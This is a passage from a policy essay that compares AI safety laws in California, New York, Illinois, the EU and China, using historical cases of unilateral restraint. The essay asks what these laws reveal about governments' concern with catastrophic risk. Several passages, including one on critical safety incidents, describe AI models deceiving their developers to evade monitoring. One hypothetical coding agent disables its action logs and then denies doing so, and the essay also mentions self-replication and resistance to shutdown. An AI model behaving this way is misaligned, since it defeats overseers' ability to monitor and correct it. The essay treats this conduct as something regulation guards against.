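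Consumers had begun to abandon CFC sprays before the ban, and some large companies had already dropped them. Even so, *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimated loss of 20 percent of the global market for DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and the other American manufacturers. The fall in demand left them with too much capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade.

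A few other countries also acted. Sweden planned to start phasing out CFC aerosols in 1979, Canada had obtained voluntary reductions, and the Netherlands required labels, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978). But Resources for the Future's *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* described most European countries and Japan as more cautious while American agencies prepared their rules. The European Community, the world's largest CFC producer, waited until 1980 to cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 percent from 1976 levels, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a Central College student essay that draws on the work of the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick. European firms could go on using cheap CFCs while American firms paid for substitutes, so the American ban gave European governments a commercial reason not to follow.

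The suspicion grew in 1986, when DuPont, after years of fighting regulation, supported an international limit on CFCs. European producers feared that the company had made a breakthrough in substitutes. According to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, many observers thought DuPont was betting on its technology and using the negotiations to create a market for it.

They were partly right. DuPont had no breakthrough in substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on them in the late 1970s, then stopped, and resumed the research only in 1986. But Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from company officials, found that DuPont did have a commercial motive. The two main CFCs barely made money, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and customers wouldn't pay that unless governments took the cheaper product away. DuPont also feared that the US government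 would otherwise impose stricter rules on American firms alone.

A European official might have mistaken DuPont's motives for Washington's. According to ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats, the US government decided to press for a 95 percent cut in global CFC production. DuPont wanted a much slower transition, over 20 or 30 years, and still maintained that the science justified a limit on CFCs but no immediate reduction. A government that cared only about DuPont's profits would have had no reason to ask for so much more than the company did. Observers of AI laws can likewise compare what a government demands with what its leading firms want.

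In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving production of certain CFCs by 1998. Benedick recalls that, even during the negotiations, few observers thought strong controls were possible. An American law passed nine years earlier had not persuaded the Europeans to accept them. By the time they signed, British scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, in 1985, and the big European producers also stood to profit from substitutes. In the early 1990s the two sides nearly swapped roles, and the Americans became the more cautious. The British company ICI had moved decisively towards chlorine-free substitutes, and most European governments now wanted earlier limits on the chlorine-based ones that DuPont was also selling.

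Banning a product at home also gives other countries a reason to doubt a government's motives when it later asks them to do the same. The 1978 ban had taken the aerosol market away from American firms, so they stood to gain from any treaty that did the same to their competitors. Europeans could therefore doubt the American campaign for a treaty even if they accepted that the ban had been sincere. Any country that passes a demanding AI law and then urges others to copy it will be open to the same doubt.

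### The Soviet nuclear test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, finally to 1 January 1987. The United States kept testing throughout, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In a speech reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, Gorbachev argued that a country can't upgrade its nuclear weapons without tests. If he was right, he gave up about a year and a half of progress while his rival continued. The sacrifice grew with each month of the moratorium, and Moscow could end it whenever it liked.

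The Reagan administration treated the Soviet testing moratorium as a propaganda ploy, Time reported. Time's *Disarming Tiff* said the brisk American refusal had in fact given Moscow an unexpected public relations advantage. A Soviet government without sincere concern could also have wanted that advantage, especially if it could do without the tests.

Past Soviet cheating on one kind of weapon also made Gorbachev's restraint on another harder to believe. In December 1985 Reagan reported a pattern of Soviet violations that included the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests and the Biological Weapons Convention. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* repeats the passage. The Americans didn't yet know the size of the Soviet biological programme, but they were right that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention.

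The United States might have refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium even if it had trusted him completely. A State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies. Whether a rival matches an act of restraint is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it believed the signal. Beijing might privately accept that a Californian law reflects sincere concern and still see no reason to pass a similar one.

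An offer of inspection did get Washington's attention. On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that if the United States joined the moratorium, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating. Moscow had for decades refused to let foreigners look around its most sensitive sites, and "suddenly, the Administration began listening," Time reported. But the United States still didn't join. In a White House statement two weeks later (Reagan Library, 1985), the administration insisted on better verification first and repeated an invitation to Soviet experts to measure an American test with their own instruments. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which showed that such checks were possible.

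American analysts also noticed evidence that Gorbachev had not intended for them. In August 1986 the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS 1986), which monitored foreign media for the US government, analysed his speech extending the moratorium. Its analysts thought the speech was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. But Gorbachev had also made unusual efforts to justify the extension to the Soviet public, which they took as a sign of puzzlement at home and possible pressure to resume testing. In the terms of the previous section, the speech was a signal and his efforts to justify the extension at home were an index. A leader whose own side objects to a measure is probably giving something up by adopting it.

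Public dismissal can also hide private interest. When Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, American officials again called it propaganda, and he asked a group of visiting congressmen why the United States didn't "catch Gorbachev at his word". Reagan's diary, quoted by the National Security Archive, shows that his first reaction was positive and that his administration studied the plan seriously, but Moscow saw little sign of this. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as all that the Soviet side could salvage from the plan.

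The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in December 1987, abolished a whole class of missiles and allowed on-site inspections, so Gorbachev's interest in nuclear cuts was real. Yet Leitenberg cites Politburo documents as proof that Gorbachev also knew about the illegal Soviet biological weapons programme, which he repeatedly denied to President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. Since he restrained one dangerous technology while lying about another, observers should be careful with AI too. A government's honesty about biological misuse, for example, may be weak evidence of how it treats loss of control.

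### Anti-satellite missiles, 2022

In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from earth against satellites. Such tests leave debris that can hit other spacecraft, and a Russian one five months earlier had produced more than 1,500 trackable pieces. The United States gave up little, because it had already shown that it could destroy a satellite and was free to keep its missiles. By the end of 2023 more than thirty countries had made the same promise, but Russia, China and India, the only other countries to have destroyed satellites this way, had not. Russia and China voted against a United Nations resolution on the subject, and Russia complained that the pledge didn't stop anyone from developing or using the weapons. Most of the countries that followed had no such tests to give up, so their number is weak evidence of whether the rivals that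 matter have changed their minds.

### When acting first helps or hurts

Economists have asked whether other countries will do more or less to reduce pollution if one country cuts its emissions before a treaty. Four models give different answers, mainly because they differ in what they assume countries are uncertain about.

*Global Environmental Problems* (Hoel 1991) assumes that other countries have no doubts about a country's unilateral pollution cuts. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that each of two countries gains 10*T* − *T*²/2 from a total cut in pollution of *T*, and that its own cut of *a* costs it *a*². Acting selfishly, each cuts 2.5, for a total of 5. If one country then raises its cut to 4 on principle, the other does best to lower its own to 2, because further cuts are worth less to it when there is less pollution left. The total rises only to 6, since the second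 country's reduction offsets a third of the first country's extra cut. More surprisingly, Hoel finds that unilateral cuts can lead to a worse treaty. A country that will cut anyway has less to bargain with, and total emissions under the eventual treaty can be higher than if it had behaved selfishly until then.

*Unilateral Actions, the Case of International Environmental Problems* (Brandt 2004) describes a country that knows more than others about the cost of reducing pollution, when costs are similar everywhere. By acting early, the country can show others that reductions are cheap, and they may then cut more themselves. An AI testing law could similarly show that testing is cheap if the country's developers complied and stayed in the lead. But under the separation condition, an unconcerned government could also have passed a rule that turns out to be cheap, so the success that encouraged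 other countries to copy the law would also make it weaker evidence of concern.

*Signaling in International Environmental Agreements* (Jakob and Lessmann, 2012) comes closest to the question about AI, because it models countries that are unsure how much others value environmental protection. Acting early can show that a country cares, which helps if its partner will cooperate only with a country that does. But when a treaty involves payments between countries, a country that cares a great deal may prefer to delay and hide its concern to avoid paying more. A government worried about AI might play down its fear for the same reason, if it expected a less worried rival to demand chips or technology in exchange for restraint.

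*Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Konrad and Thum, 2014) finds that early commitments make an agreement less likely when negotiators don't know each other's true costs or benefits. To see why, suppose country A can offer 10 units of restraint, each worth 1 to country B, and B's private cost of joining is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. B joins if its cost is below 10, a chance of 50 percent. If A has already committed to 4 units, it has only 6 left to offer, and the chance falls to 30 percent.

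Trust can offset this loss. Suppose B at first sees only a 50 percent chance that A will deliver what it promises. The offer of 10 units is then worth 5 to B, which has a 25 percent chance of joining. If A acts early and has 6 units left, the offer is worth more than 5 only if B's trust rises above 83 percent. A country that gives away more in advance therefore has to gain more trust to make up for it. This favours laws that demand enough to be informative but leave the largest concessions, such as limits on the size of training runs, for negotiation.

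### How AI differs from these cases

Unilateral restraint by the four governments did not persuade any of their main rivals to match it promptly. Each rival could explain the restraint in another way, as cover for a hidden programme, a commercial plan, a propaganda campaign, or the result of having already finished testing a weapon. Some of these explanations were at least partly true. The 1985 offer of inspections and the discovery of the ozone hole changed attitudes more than the size of the sacrifice did. An analyst might reasonably expect other countries to receive a new AI law similarly.

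Checking compliance will often be harder for AI than it was for nuclear tests or satellites. Seismometers can detect a large underground explosion from far away, and radar can track satellite debris. Biological weapons are a closer match for AI. The Soviet institutes did some civilian work as cover, about 15 percent of the total according to the CISSM slides, and the West learned the scale of the programme only after an institute director defected in 1989. Similarly, a data centre training a forbidden model may look the same from outside as one training a permitted model. Foreign observers can read the law and count the fines, but they can still suspect that the dangerous work has moved elsewhere, as Soviet scientists heard it had from the American laboratories.

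In three of the cases the government owned the technology and could stop by giving an order. Private companies build most frontier models, so the CFC ban, which also restricted private companies, is a better guide. Firms can fight a law, weaken it or, like DuPont, discover that they might profit from it. Because some of this happens in public, foreign observers have evidence that Moscow never had about Fort Detrick, the Army's main biological weapons laboratory, but they also have more motives to suspect. The CFC comparison is still too favourable in one way, because scientists from any country could measure the ozone layer for themselves, and within a few years of the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole they had strong evidence of what was causing it. Governments that disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe have no single measurement like this to settle the question.

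## Which duties in the Chinese, European and American rules address catastrophic risk

Governments have no shared measurement of the danger, so a foreign observer has to start from what each law requires companies to do. The relevant details are the harm the law defines, the companies it covers, what they must do before releasing a model, who sees the results, and what happens to a company that disobeys. California's law is a good first example because its definitions are unusually explicit.

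### How California defines a catastrophe

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. A copy of the text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

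- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a catastrophe, well below the toll of many plane crashes. But the definition leaves out most of what people usually complain about in AI, such as biased hiring tools, deepfakes and offensive content, so a legislature that wanted to control speech or protect shoppers would gain almost nothing from it. The definition also excludes harm that builds up gradually, because it requires a "single incident", and the act exempts lawful federal activity.

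The act covers frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. All of them must report serious incidents, but only "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, must write a safety framework, and only they can be fined. A small company with a very capable model must therefore report a dangerous incident but faces no fine under the act for hiding it. A model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue, so lawmakers thinking only of catastrophe would have had little reason to exempt small companies.

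A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or at release. The act doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is too dangerous. The company chooses its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less.

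*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) surveys the state's laws and found none that set a standard a frontier model must meet before release. A California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" in its analysis. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the act is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three state laws, defends this choice, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

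The public can read the frameworks and release reports, except for parts redacted to protect trade secrets or security. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office confidentially within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report that anonymises and combines the incidents, so a foreign analyst will learn little about any one case. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

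One kind of critical safety incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. For example, a company's coding agent might switch off the software that logs its actions and then deny having done so. The company would have to tell the state if this showed a materially higher risk. But the company is the first to judge whether it did, and may prefer to treat the event as a bug.

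### What New York and Illinois added

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill that, as the Carnegie Endowment described it in July 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Legislators later replaced most of it with California's wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original covered developers based on their computing spending, while the amended act covers "large frontier developers" and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

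The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules.

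The act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. Although this resembles a licensing requirement, developers only have to give their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and nothing about what the model can do. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A government could want these contact details whether or not it was concerned about catastrophic risk.

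Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's framework requirements, and must show the auditor unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, in the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, has the same thresholds as California's. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, reports that the incident deadlines and fines match New York's.

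An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but may not catch one whose framework is weak. Illinois nevertheless kept an audit duty after similar proposals had failed elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that drafts in both California and New York required outside evaluators at some stage, but the final texts made them optional. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual audits and the ability to shut models down. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory outside verification and kill switches, according to Moses.

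Legislators in both states knew of duties that could stop or delay a dangerous model, but the laws that took effect do not include them. An observer who reads only the final laws would miss this history. The laws are better evidence of belief in the risk than of willingness to make sacrifices to reduce it.

### The European Union's systemic-risk duties

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. One of the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, mentions weapons, self-replicating models and problems of control, but also bias and disinformation. A government worried mainly about discrimination or election interference could have written the same definition.

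The European duties are in Articles 51 to 55 of the EU AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a model is in the systemic-risk class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Articles 53 and 54 have little to do with catastrophic risk. Article 53 requires technical documentation and a copyright policy from providers of general-purpose models, and Article 54 requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU.

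Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. These duties are worded very generally. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center points out that general-purpose AI fits awkwardly into a law built on product safety, where, in the center's view, the EU relies on manufacturers' own declarations of conformity.

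The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives the details. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with Article 55. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory decides in advance what level of risk it will accept and sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office by the time of release. Signatories also commit not to go ahead with a model that poses an unacceptable risk until they have reduced that risk. None of the three American state laws contains an equivalent rule, although companies also set their own limits under the European code.

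The Code generally calls for outside evaluators. According to CSIS, a provider may skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the coding agent that switched off its logs caused no harm, its action would probably not count as a serious incident in Europe, though the provider might include it in its next risk assessment.

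A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission that it complies by other means. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

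The EU's lower computing threshold also covers more models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that three models were above 10^26 operations and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. Companies rarely publish these figures, so the real numbers may be higher. The EU may cover more models because its list of harms is wider and weaker models could also cause some of them, so the broader coverage isn't necessarily a sign of greater fear of catastrophe.

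### China's binding rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, give officials more control over the launch of an AI service than any American state has. Under Article 17, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China can in effect keep a chatbot off the market by not accepting the filing.

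The duty in Article 17 of the Chinese measures depends on a service's audience, so it covers a chatbot with modest abilities and many users. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train the most dangerous model in the country, use it only internally, and have no duty under the measures. American state laws require reports on that kind of use.

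The technical standard behind the assessment has the same focus. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued it in February 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Companies test a model with at least 2,000 questions. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must decline at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse.

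A government with no fear of AI catastrophe could want all of this. But the 2024 standard also told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including models deceiving people, copying themselves or modifying themselves, and to the risk of people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. This advice came with no test, score or deadline. It is still some evidence of sincere concern because it appeared in a technical document for Chinese engineers, which had few foreign readers to impress.

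Breaking the Interim Measures can lead to a warning, an order to correct the problem or a suspension of the service, as well as penalties under older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) calls China's practice of adding such rules one at a time a "small-incision" approach.

### Loss of control in China's non-binding documents

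China's clearest language about catastrophe is in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which carries no penalties. TC260 published it in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, the framework warned that future AI might obtain resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

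A second version, published in September 2025, added the possibility that an AI's intelligence could leap suddenly before it began to gather resources. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. In mid-September 2026, AsiaOne still treated the 2025 version as the newer of the two.

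Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, interpret the second version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. They describe it as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, which is not quite the same as the leadership's view. According to China Daily, one of those experts, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework aimed to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

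The frameworks are also meant for foreign readers, and TC260 issued its own English text of the first one. According to its introduction, reprinted in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the document is meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments and international organisations. A government that wanted to look responsible abroad would have had good reason to include a paragraph on runaway AI, so that paragraph is weaker evidence of sincere concern than the similar advice in the technical standard. The expanded language in the later version is slightly better evidence, because China had already got most of the diplomatic benefit from the first.

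The framework could have practical effect if regulators build on it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC as in no hurry to issue new binding law after its generative AI rules, and as keeping its influence through TC260's annual updates. One sign of regulators building on the framework would be turning its warning about self-replication into a test that a model can fail.

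In May 2026 the CAC and two economic ministries issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to AsiaOne, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

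In the Chinese guidelines on AI agents, "loss of control" could mean something much smaller than in the frameworks. A CAC official introduced the guidelines by talking about phone assistants and similar products, in a question-and-answer session translated in Sinocism's *《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》答记者问* (2026). If such an assistant buys the wrong plane ticket, its owner has lost control of it in a sense that concerns consumer agencies. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), links the guidelines to "AI plus", a campaign to spread AI through the economy. The Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (2026) lists their principles, which include innovation and practical use as well as keeping agents "safe and controllable".

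Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls the guidelines high-level opinions that prepare for later regulation. Standards may come next. The newsletter article *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight standards for agents. The report mostly covers everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, though it also suggests limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. A compulsory test of whether an agent resists shutdown would be much stronger evidence of concern than either the guidelines or the report.

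### The rules side by side

| | China: 2023 measures and technical standard | China: frameworks and agent guidelines | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mostly unlawful or politically sensitive content, discrimination and violations of rights | Many risks, including loss of control | Systemic risks; the Code names weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind |
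| Who is covered | Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | No fixed threshold | Models above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties also require revenue over $500 million |
| Before release | Security assessment and filing | Nothing binding | Risk assessment, mitigation and a report on the model | Published framework and risk summaries |
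| Who sees the results | Regulators | No reporting duty | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The public, with redactions; state agencies for internal use and incidents; auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | None specific to frontier models | None | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
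| Maximum penalty | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws | None | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in the others |

### Duties that make sense only if catastrophe is possible

An observer can judge whether a duty reflects concern about catastrophic risk by asking who would still want it if AI catastrophe were impossible. Censors would still want China's filing system and most of its 31 risk tests. Consumer agencies would also want the rules on agents that act without permission, and copyright owners would want Article 53 of the EU AI Act. Almost any regulator would find New York's register of owners useful.

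Both the EU and the American laws include a duty to protect model weights. This keeps dangerous models away from terrorists, but a government that cared only about winning the AI race would want it at least as much, to stop rivals from stealing its companies' work. The duty may therefore be no evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

Whistleblower protection and outside audits also serve many purposes, including catching ordinary corporate misconduct. They are stronger evidence of concern about catastrophic risk when the law ties them to that risk, as California does with its protections for safety staff and Illinois does with its audits. The evidence then comes mainly from what the complaint or audit is about.

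The Code directly requires an assessment of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the state laws require large developers to explain how they assess this. These duties are hard to explain unless governments fear mass death, so an observer should count them as evidence of concern about misuse. They are little evidence of concern about loss of control, because a government could take terrorism very seriously and still think that runaway AI was science fiction.

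A government unconcerned about catastrophic risk would have the least reason to impose duties about models that act against their own developers. The state laws require developers to report catastrophic risk from models that no customer has used, and to report models that deceive them, even if nobody has been hurt. The Code requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to commit not to proceed if that risk is unacceptable. None of these duties helps a government censor speech, protect consumers or favour local companies.

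These duties have almost no side benefit in the sense used in the separation condition. They also impose little burden, so they would be weak evidence if the lawmakers valued foreign approval highly. But state legislators in California or New York have little to gain from China's approval, so the duties are closer to an index of concern than to a signal. Because the three state laws are near-copies of one another, they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

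China's binding generative AI rules contain no duty that addresses catastrophic risk. By the earlier calculation, that absence should lower an observer's estimate of Chinese concern only slightly, and the warnings in the standard and the frameworks raise it back up a little.

A government might want even the reports on internal use for economic or military reasons, since confidential updates every three months about unreleased models could show how far its companies had got. California's law suits that purpose poorly, because the company sends only a summary of its risk assessments and chooses what to test. A requirement to report the models' full capabilities, with no mention of danger, would suit it much better.

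## What military and national-security exemptions reveal

The AI laws described so far impose duties on companies but not on armed forces or intelligence agencies. In three of the four earlier cases of unilateral restraint, governments limited their own armed forces: Nixon gave up biological weapons, Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests, and the United States stopped destructive anti-satellite tests. A suspicious observer can fairly ask why AI laws don't do the same.

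### What the laws leave out

Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act doesn't affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the work. It also doesn't apply to AI systems that anyone, whether a company or a ministry, sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

The word "exclusively" narrows the second exclusion. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou 2024) points out that a system must comply if the police also use it for ordinary law enforcement, so a supplier with both kinds of customer may have to build two versions. The exclusion also covers AI *systems*, meaning finished products, but the systemic-risk duties apply to the general-purpose *models* inside them. A company that sells a frontier model to the European public therefore has those duties even if an army uses the model too.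 A defence ministry that trained a model for itself and never put it on the market would probably have no duties.

Article 2 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) limits the rules to services for the public in mainland China. This excludes an army's internal systems, although the text never mentions the military. An earlier draft applied to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, and the final version dropped "develops", according to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The draft wouldn't have covered a system built only for the army either.

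The three American state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms. The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also define the "person" who can be a frontier developer as nongovernmental, so neither would cover a federal laboratory that trained its own model. New York also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium that isn't a defence project. Unlike the other two laws, the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

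The federal exclusion applies only to the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a frontier model that kills or injures someone, whether or not the incident falls under that definition. If operators lost control of a model in a Pentagon supply system and someone died as a result, the developer would apparently still have to tell the state, unless a federal contract or secrecy law forbade it.

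### The argument from exemptions

Someone who wanted to dismiss these laws as insincere could argue like this:

1. A government that feared losing control of AI would fear it most in military systems.
2. The government has chosen to leave those systems free of safety rules.
3. So it doesn't really fear losing control of AI.

A military exemption may be evidence that a government is not sincerely worried about losing control of AI, but it is almost no evidence against concern about misuse. A government worried about terrorists making a pathogen has no particular reason to regulate its own soldiers.

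A government could reasonably worry more about a company's next AI model than about anything its army owns, even though military systems have weapons and outsiders can't inspect them. An AI that escapes human control would most likely be a very capable general-purpose model, and companies build nearly all of those. A drone that recognises tanks can kill the wrong people without being able to copy itself to another computer.

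That defence weakens as armies adopt commercial models. Vogiatzoglou cites an account in which companies usually develop the valuable AI and armed forces adopt it later. In that case, the civilian duties apply to the model before the army receives it, but not to what the army does next. The army might retrain the model, remove its refusals or connect it to weapons, and the European exclusion expressly covers use "with or without modification".

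Lawmakers often lack the power to cover military systems, so leaving them out isn't necessarily a choice. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act bases the military exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and adds that public international law is the better framework for defence. American states have even less choice, since the US Constitution doesn't let them regulate federal operations. In China, seven civilian bodies issued the Interim Measures, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Central Military Commission.

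Limits on the EU's legal competence only partly explain the exemptions. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the national-security exception covers only what governments do themselves, and that EU rules apply when governments impose duties on private companies in a field of EU law. According to Vogiatzoglou, member states responded in 2021 by proposing a wider exception for a privacy regulation that would also cover private firms. The AI Act uses nearly the same wording, which arguably conflicts with the court's case law. Governments also obtained a national-security exemption in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, even though the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion.

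So European governments wanted more freedom than the treaties clearly gave them, but that history has much more to do with surveillance than with losing control of AI. The 2020 case was about retaining communications data, and critics of the AI Act's exception fear that governments will stretch it to cover things like border management. A government that wanted to keep its surveillance powers would want the exception whatever it believed about losing control of AI.

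China's leaders could also have issued rules that their ministries lacked the authority to issue. The State Council and the Central Military Commission sometimes issue regulations together, as they did for drone flights in 2023. They didn't do so for generative AI, but this is weak evidence of indifference, because the Interim Measures are mostly about what the public reads and sees.

Secrecy is another innocent explanation for the exemptions, but only a partial one. It is a good reason to keep the results of oversight from the public, but a poor reason to have no oversight. No army would publish a safety framework that revealed what its models can do. But Illinois, partly to protect national security, lets developers require auditors to read sensitive documents on site and restrict the notes they take. A government could send inspectors with security clearances into military programmes on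 similar terms.

Military AI that is exempt from a civilian law may still be subject to other rules. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, and Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* explains that the directive applies to suppliers through procurement terms. The 2023 version also calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. This is evidence that American officials have thought about weapons acting in ways nobody intended. But the directive is about weapons that select and attack targets, which pose a different problem from a general-purpose model that writes code on a military network. It is also an internal policy, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress.

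### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

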